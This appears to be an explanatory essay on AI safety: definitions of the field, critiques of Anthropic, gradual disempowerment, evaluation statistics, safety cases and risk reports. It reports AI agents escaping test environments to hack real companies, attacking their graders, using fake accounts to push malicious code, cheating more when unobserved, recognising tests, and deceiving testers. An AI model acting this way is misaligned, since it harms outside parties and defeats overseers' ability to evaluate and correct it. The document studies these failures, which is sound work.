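Suppose a company trains a model to summarise patients' records, and a hospital buys it. The model itself is unsafe if it invents an allergy, explains to a user how to poison someone, or deceives the people testing it. Even if it does none of this, the hospital can use it dangerously. Doctors who find the summaries reliable may stop opening the full record, and then nobody notices the rare summary that leaves out a drug. Or the hospital may let the model change doses in the pharmacy system, a job nobody tested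 it for.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this point in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). When someone asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's staff, the request can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because the thief can add the harmful link afterwards. More training won't solve this, but an email filter might. Good safeguards can also make a flawed model safe to use, for example if a pharmacist checks every line it writes. The argument is weaker for a model that can get around its safeguards.

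The company could sell the hospital a faultless product and still behave recklessly by hiding accidents or training a far more capable model with poor security. A careful company can also release a dangerous product, as General Motors did with CFCs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their conduct, and it failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this approach penalises open models, since the businesses that download them can add the controls they need. A responsible hospital can do this, but a criminal can download the same model and remove its controls, so Mistral's decision to publish it also matters.

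Finally, society could come to harm even if every company and hospital were careful. If junior doctors used to learn by writing the summaries that AI now writes, there may be too few doctors in twenty years who can spot a bad one. If all hospitals rely on the same model, one hidden fault can affect them all at once. Inspecting a single hospital would reveal neither problem.

### How broad should the field be?

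Researchers also disagree about which harms belong to the field of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) include all of them. They say a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of racial bias in lending software therefore counts just as much as a study of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

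Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against two narrower views of AI safety. One limits the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as human extinction. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They look for the best definition to have, one that explains what the recognised projects in the field have in common and helps reduce harm.

Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Some of the catastrophes people fear, such as the collapse of democratic control, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study. Limiting the definition of AI safety to future catastrophe hides these connections, while limiting it to engineering excludes research that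 almost everyone in the field accepts as safety work, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reason to seek power.

To show that their definition would also reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The other two do the same, but one gives low priority to anything that isn't about future catastrophe, and the other to anything that isn't engineering. These restrictions can only push good projects down the list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that such restrictions would allow gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments on today's models, but only the one that mentions future superintelligent systems would count as safety research. And a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products it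 sells now.

An obvious worry is that work on preventing catastrophes would suffer. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't.

This reply assumes that people can rank projects by the harm they will prevent. Researchers can do this roughly for lending software, because they can count the people it wrongly refused. They have no such count for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a committee comparing the two will tend to fund the project that has data and victims who can complain. A separate field with its own money protects work on catastrophes from that comparison. It also matters that extinction can't be corrected, whereas a bank can compensate the people it refused. And under a broad definition of safety, a company could report a large safety budget while spending most of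 it on stopping its chatbot from swearing.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet the institute kept working on fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons, so its work fits neither of the narrower views of safety. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

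Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about what "safe" means, since it would be odd to call lending software safe while it was ruining people. Their view of priorities is less convincing. A funder could accept their definition and still reserve a fixed share of its money for catastrophic risks, because it knows its estimates are least reliable there.

### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* of 18 November 2026, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", is about conduct and society. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised it, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories rarely agree about AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open models and "accelerationists", who want AI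 built as fast as possible.

The signatories did not have to agree on what makes a model safe, because the statement makes no claim about how Claude behaves. Someone who saw only the headline, however, might conclude that Claude gives dangerous answers. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing, weakening its pledges, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It also accuses the company of trying to "amass power", which is a worry about society. The organisers write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. So someone could sign the statement and still think Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

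Anthropic's chief executive judges the company by its effect on the whole industry. In the November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other developers adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. New recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest in the practices. Amodei argues that Anthropic can in this way make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Amodei admits a tension, because a leading company has the most influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

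Nobody knows the numbers needed to settle this, but an invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company with a 2% chance considers joining them.

| What happens | Risk from each of the three | Risk from the newcomer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 5% | none | 14.3% |
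| It joins, and the others carry on as before | 5% | 2% | 16.0% |
| It joins, and the others copy its safeguards | 4% | 2% | 13.3% |
| It joins, and the others hurry to keep up | 6% | 2% | 18.6% |

The newcomer is always safer than its rivals, but it makes the world safer only if its example lowers each rival's risk below about 4.4%. Amodei's account of recruitment is some evidence that rivals copy good practices, but METR's finding that Anthropic has probably doubled its pace also gives some reason to think they are under pressure to hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

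Even the best case in this example has a 13% chance of catastrophe, which few people would accept. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same distinction about Anthropic, which can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, discusses the moral question in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares is not sure whether being safer than other developers justifies building a technology that threatens everyone, but argues that anyone who does build it has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Amodei's proposal for laws that would slow down every developer is a step of that kind. Given their charge of self-serving lobbying, the signatories would probably want to see the details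 first.

### Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

Six days after the statement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

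Keeping a model inside the company removes some dangers. Criminals cannot rent it, hospitals do not come to depend on it, and the company can switch it off without cutting off any customers. The decision is also easier to correct, since the company can still release the model later.

It does nothing about a model that attacks outsiders from within the company. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how they got onto the internet from internal test environments that were supposed to be secure. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task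 and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Hugging Face was not a customer for these models, which OpenAI had not released.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees may give a model access to source code, passwords and computing power that no customer would get. If it helps to train its successor, it may pass on a fault that nobody has found. Outside researchers also lose the chance to look for such faults.

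It would also harm society if the strongest models stayed inside two or three companies, because a few thousand employees would have much better tools for science, software and persuasion than everyone else. Some people who spoke to Mills favour keeping the models inside and giving outsiders products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. This would probably reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would also give the companies more of the power that the statement's signatories fear.

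### Losing influence without any malfunction

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their society even if no AI model ever escaped or disobeyed. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Songs and political ideas spread only if people pass them on. This need gives leverage even to people who cannot vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. They lose that leverage if AI can do the same work more cheaply.

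This could happen even while a country grows richer. Suppose its income is $1 trillion a year, of which $600 billion is wages and the rest is profit, and the government taxes both at 25%. It collects $250 billion, 60% of it from wages. Then AI triples the country's income, and wages fall to $300 billion. At the same tax rate, the government now collects $750 billion, but only 10% of it comes from wages, so it has much less reason to fear a strike.

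Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in one institution would speed up changes in the others. Companies with few workers and large profits would lobby for favourable laws, and governments that depended on those companies would pass them. A company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind faster rivals. Each step could bring cheaper goods or better services, and nobody would have to intend the result. Eventually, people might be unable to regain their influence or even get what they need to live.

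Good advice does not solve a problem in which anyone who acts alone loses. Fishing crews, for example, have knowingly depleted a sea's fish because any crew that cut back alone would have lost out to the others. This weakens the objection that AI systems that really served their users would warn them and help them organise. The objection still has some force, because AI could also make agreements easier to negotiate and enforce.

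Other critics reply that people can have power without working. Pensioners own property and vote, and politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny this, but they give reasons to doubt that it would last. Many people own no shares, and a pensioner's shares are worth something only while courts protect them. Today's courts and governments still depend on millions of working people.

Oil-rich countries are a partial test, because their governments need little tax from their citizens but still need people to run their offices and armies. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, so strong institutions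 may survive if they exist before the oil money arrives.

Collingridge's power problem would be unusually severe if people lost influence to AI gradually. Governments already measure the share of national income that goes to wages, and if it fell they could raise taxes on profits or give citizens company shares. But people who wait until the loss is obvious will already have lost some of the influence they would need to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues have described a way that this could happen, but they have not shown that it is likely. Their scenario depends on AI replacing most human work, including work that customers prefer people to do.

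### Surviving and flourishing

A society could avoid all these harms and still make poor use of AI, just as a medicine can be safe and cure nobody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that safety doesn't cover everything good, and they place research on AI that promotes human flourishing, along with much work on justice and legitimate power, outside the field of safety. Missed benefits can matter as much as accidents. Amodei, for example, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

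The philosopher William MacAskill argued in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that people who care about the long run pay too little attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. MacAskill scores the future from 0, if humanity does not survive, to 1, for the best future it could realistically achieve. The expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the average score if humanity survives. In one illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and the average score is only 0.1, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it by 0.02, to 0.1, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 0.72, to 0.8, a gain 36 times as large. This calculation compares the size of the two problems and does not show which is easier to solve.

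The result depends heavily on the score of 0.1. If surviving futures scored 0.9 on average, making survival certain would add 0.18 and perfecting those futures would add only 0.08, so survival would matter more.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a low score by arguing that a single moral mistake could destroy most of the value of a future that looks good to the people in it. Many prosperous past societies relied on slavery. A future society might be rich, free and peaceful but treat animals cruelly, or mistreat digital minds that can suffer.

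They also suggest that the value of a future may depend on several things that multiply together. If there are five and a society gets each one 60% right, its score is 0.6^5, or about 0.08. If each instead contributes an equal share to a total, the score is 0.6. Multiplication is plausible for some combinations, since great wealth is worth little to people who live in terror, but less plausible for others, since poor art does not spoil good health. The scale also matters, because the score is relative to the best possible future. If that future fills many galaxies with happy lives, one worth a tenth as much could still be far better than anything people have known.

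### Can safety keep the question open?

People disagree deeply about what the best future would be, which is ambiguity in Stirling's sense. Some would like to see space full of happy digital minds, and others would find that horrifying. Some care most about wild nature, and others about religious salvation. People agree much more easily that extinction, mass torture and permanent tyranny are bad. A government that tries to prevent those can claim wide support, but one that tries to bring about the best future has to choose some people's idea of it over other people's.

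In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then take a long time to reflect on what kind of future it wants. Preventing irreversible harm leaves that choice to later generations, who may know more.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill doubts that the choice will stay open for long, because advanced AI could make institutions last indefinitely. A dictator with an army of obedient machines that enforced fixed instructions might no longer have to worry about death or disloyal generals. The first groups to settle space might also keep what they claimed. The values of whoever held power at the time could then shape everything that followed, even if nobody died.

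Ord can answer that this would be an existential catastrophe, because Ord's definition covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including a tyranny that nobody can escape. That removes much of the disagreement, but it leaves the possibility of a future that people could still improve but never do. Reflection helps only if it changes how people behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to agree on the right values. They are somewhat more hopeful about bargaining, in which groups that want different things each get what matters most to them.

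Ord's proposal to keep the question open does not require postponing every benefit of AI. A society could use AI in medicine now and put off the decisions hardest to reverse, such as giving machines permanent control of its courts or its army. Postponing every benefit would do too much harm, since people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

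## How could anyone show that an advanced AI system is safe?

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records needs reasons to trust it with that job. Most of the evidence about frontier AI comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. How much a good result proves depends on how many tests were run and on several assumptions that are doubtful for AI.

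### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital tests a model on 300 records and finds no dangerous mistakes. The model may still make them. If it made one per 1,000 records on average, it would have a 74% chance of making none in 300.

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a clean run proves. Call the chance of failure in each trial *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound, they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

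(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after 300 trials without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, because at any higher rate there would be less than about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

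| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

People use the most popular models more than a billion times a week. Developers can run millions of short automated conversations, but the most important tests for dangerous behaviour are long and expensive, because an agent may work for hours with real tools. Forty runs of such a test without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

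### Tests and real use

The rule of three also makes four assumptions that are hard to justify for AI: that the tests resemble real use, that the trials are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

Tests can resemble real use only if somebody knows what real use will be. The forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI* points out that evaluators put models in predefined settings with limited options, while customers and attackers can present them with anything. Attackers are a particular problem because they don't pick their requests at random. A fault that appears in one in ten million ordinary conversations may never affect an ordinary user, but an attacker can search for it and then use it every day.

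Trials of an AI model are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers write 1,000 situations and have a program produce 3,000 variations of each by changing names and wording, for a total of three million trials. If the model handles all variations of a situation in the same way, the testers learn only as much as they would from 1,000 trials, and the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

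Testers can also miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude had been connected to the internet by mistake and broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but it had overlooked another set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, though it relies on Claude to judge the behaviour of other Claude models.

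The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes its counts of models cheating in its evaluations as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that looks for cheating may miss some. If testers notice only a share *d* of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If they catch one failure in ten, three million apparently clean trials support a bound of only 1 in 100,000.

### Models that recognise tests

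Most machines behave the same whether or not an inspector is present, but some Volkswagen diesel cars did not. In 2015 US regulators announced that the company had programmed them to detect an emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because its training data include writing about how researchers test models and because artificial situations often contain clues.

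AISI tests some models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. This does not show that the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result. If a model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, the suspicion would not help it to behave well only when someone was checking.

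Anthropic's measurement comes closer to capturing how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In its audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company hardly estimates whether those choices became more careful, less careful, or just different.

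One small experiment suggests that an AI system may behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat, then added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a tester who saw 7% would have underestimated the rate outside tests by a factor of nearly five.

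Passing a test is evidence that a model will behave well in real use only to the extent that a model that would behave badly would have failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave seriously in real use, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If a badly behaved model would pass only 1% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of serious misbehaviour from 10% to about 0.1%. If a badly behaved model can recognise the tests and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. More tests of the same kind would not help much, since the model would recognise those too.

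A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

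Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because the same faulty reasoning could occur in real use.

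Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognized the test. Both explanations predict a good result, so repeating the test cannot settle the disagreement. Researchers would need tests that models cannot tell from real work, or a reliable way to find out what a model would do if it did not suspect a test.

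### How a safety case works

No practical number of tests can settle whether an advanced system is safe, so some developers have begun to write something like a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required every offshore operator to submit a safety case to a regulator.

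A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. The arguments explain why the evidence supports a claim, and why the smaller claims together are enough. A hospital's main claim might be that a model is safe for summarising records as long as a pharmacist checks each summary. It could support this with two smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
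|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out a drug in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries | 3,000 test records with no omission | The rule of three applies because the records are a random sample of the hospital's own |
| A pharmacist misses no more than 1 omission in 20 | A trial in which researchers planted errors | Pharmacists are as alert in daily work as they were in the trial |

Together these claims imply that fewer than 1 in 20,000 summaries would reach a doctor with a drug missing. A critic can now see which claim to attack. The weakest is that pharmacists stay alert, since people who check thousands of correct summaries tend to stop looking closely. If pharmacists began to miss half the omissions, the figure would rise to 1 in 2,000.

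The organisation that writes a safety case usually wants to use the system, so it may collect evidence for a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the main dangers and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years. A safety case is therefore most useful when someone with the time and knowledge to find its mistakes reads it before anyone relies on it.

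### Inability, safeguards and dispositions

Developers of frontier AI have three main ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe. They can argue that it lacks the ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it would not try because its dispositions are good enough to trust.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot do serious harm, whatever it might be inclined to do and whoever gives it orders. To check this, testers give the model tasks that it would have to be able to do to cause such harm. If it fails all of them despite the testers' best efforts to help it succeed, it probably lacks the ability. A model might fail on purpose, but developers can look for signs of that.

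This argument weakens as models improve, because testers learn a model's limits from the tasks it fails, and a better model fails fewer of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks and gave them to Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend among models and a little information from Anthropic. *The perilous state of frontier AI* recounts that METR also tried and failed that month to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own.

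Evaluators can write harder tasks, but a task that takes an expert several weeks also takes a long time to write and check, and the next model may solve it. Eventually, it may no longer be true that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. A model that can do most of a security expert's work has that ability, and better tests would only confirm it.

A developer then has to rely more on safeguards, such as confining a model to a closed test environment, filtering dangerous requests, and having a second model read the first one's actions and written reasoning. An argument from safeguards can work even if the model is misaligned, as long as the safeguards hold against that model and the company actually runs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which the second condition was not met. Anthropic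 introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. During those eleven months, a safety case that cited the filters would have been wrong about where they applied, however well they had performed in tests.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in monitoring too. METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and later sent a staff member to do the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company can repair a weakness once it knows about it, but AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model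 is about to do, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

The argument from dispositions would still apply to a model that was both very capable and able to defeat its safeguards, but it is the hardest to support. The evidence comes mostly from the model's behaviour in tests (which a capable model may recognise), from knowledge of how the developer trained it, and from still imperfect tools for reading its internal activity. As models improve, developers will therefore probably have to rely more on this argument and less on the one that is easiest to check.

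### Anthropic's risk reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. They concluded that the risk of a misaligned model's actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The review *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls the report the first thing like a safety case that a developer had written for a model.

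Later reports covered more dangers and drew more criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It also rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in that rating than it had been in February because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

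The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, which use all three lines of argument:

| Subject | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Ability | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide |
| Dispositions | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| Dispositions | Severe misalignment that nobody has found and that affects the model's behaviour generally is very unlikely |
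| Dispositions | Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| Safeguards | They would likely prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or the kind limited to some contexts |
| Safeguards | They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from general misalignment |
| Completeness | The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong |
| Tampering | The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

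Safeguards get the weakest rating where the model's misalignment is general and nobody knows about it, so the case depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. In Anthropic's own rating, each argument makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

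Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument divides those odds by five. After four independent arguments, the odds are 1 to 625, or about 0.16%. But the arguments may share a flaw. For example, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have revealed misalignment, and the latest alignment tests may miss the same problems. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes all four arguments worthless, the overall chance of misalignment is about 5%, roughly 30 times higher. As with the imaginary ship, most of the danger comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

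Anthropic acknowledges some of this. It lists, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, hide stronger abilities than it believes, and change suddenly as they grow larger. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment. That review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it adds little evidence about whether Claude is misaligned, because a misaligned Claude could also write a favourable review.

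### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. The companies METR assesses also give it access to models and let it use them for free, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

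The review was nevertheless severe. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

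It can be reasonable to accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, because the risk can be low even if misalignment is fairly likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a 1% chance that a misaligned model of its ability could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk is then 1 in 1,000. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned, but there is a 30% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned, the risk rises thirtyfold, to 3 in 100.

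Anthropic could fairly reply that it claimed only that the risk was low, and that nobody knows how to rule out misalignment confidently. It also gave critics far more to examine than a company that publishes no such argument. But METR's review implies that the claim needs to be justified again after every substantial improvement in ability, and that the part of the case that held up best in July will be the first to stop being valid. By the time the review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the period it covered, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. When models improve as fast as Anthropic's have lately, a judgement based on their limits may be out of date by the time anyone can check it.

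### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also use evidence to decide against a release. OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back.

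OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to sell within weeks, so its tests were more than a formality. The decision also fits the pattern in AISI's work that bad results are more informative than good ones. If a model deceives its testers even though it may suspect a test, it could well deceive customers too. Perfect behaviour in the same tests is less informative because the model might have recognised them.

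Outsiders know much less about the standard that the model failed to meet. OpenAI set that standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so nobody else can tell whether its earlier models passed comfortably or barely. OpenAI also still had the model internally, where the argument for its safety would have to rest on safeguards.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Fixing a fault and retesting is normal engineering, but the results can mislead if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose each adjusted version is still deceptive but has a 20% chance of passing the tests, either by luck or because it has learned to recognize them. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. A developer can guard against this problem by reserving some tests that are never used to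 guide training and running them only once, at the end.

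## When should society wait, and when should it proceed and learn?

No test or safety case removes every doubt about a new technology, so people have to decide whether to use it while some doubt remains. American health officials faced such a choice in March 1976. A new strain of swine flu had infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one, and it resembled the virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that one adviser suggested making enough vaccine for the whole country and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and about 40 million people received the vaccine that year. The epidemic never came, but some of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves.

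Storing the vaccine would have kept open the option of using it. Economists have worked out when such an option is worth its cost.

### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States, and Claude Henry in France, studied irreversible decisions, such as clearing an ancient forest. They showed that comparing average benefits with average costs leads people to go ahead too often, because it ignores that acting now gives up the chance to use any information that arrives later.

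Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 50 in the second period if people are still using it. At the start, nobody knows whether it is harmful.

| Choice in the first period | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Use it, with no way to stop | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| Wait while research reveals the truth | 0 + 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
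| Wait, when only use would reveal the truth | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Use it, with the freedom to stop | 10 + 0.7 × 10 | 17 |
| Run a pilot at a tenth of the scale, with the freedom to stop | 1 + 0.7 × 10 | 8 |

If people start using the technology and cannot stop, they gain 10 in each of the two periods and lose 15 on average (30% of 50), which leaves 5. A government that considered only using it now or never would therefore go ahead. But if research during the first period can show whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 7. The government gives up the first 10, then has a 70% chance of finding that the technology is safe and gaining 10 in the second period. With these gains and losses, waiting for research is better than irreversible use whenever the chance of harm is above 25%, even though irreversible use has a positive expected value until that chance reaches 40%.

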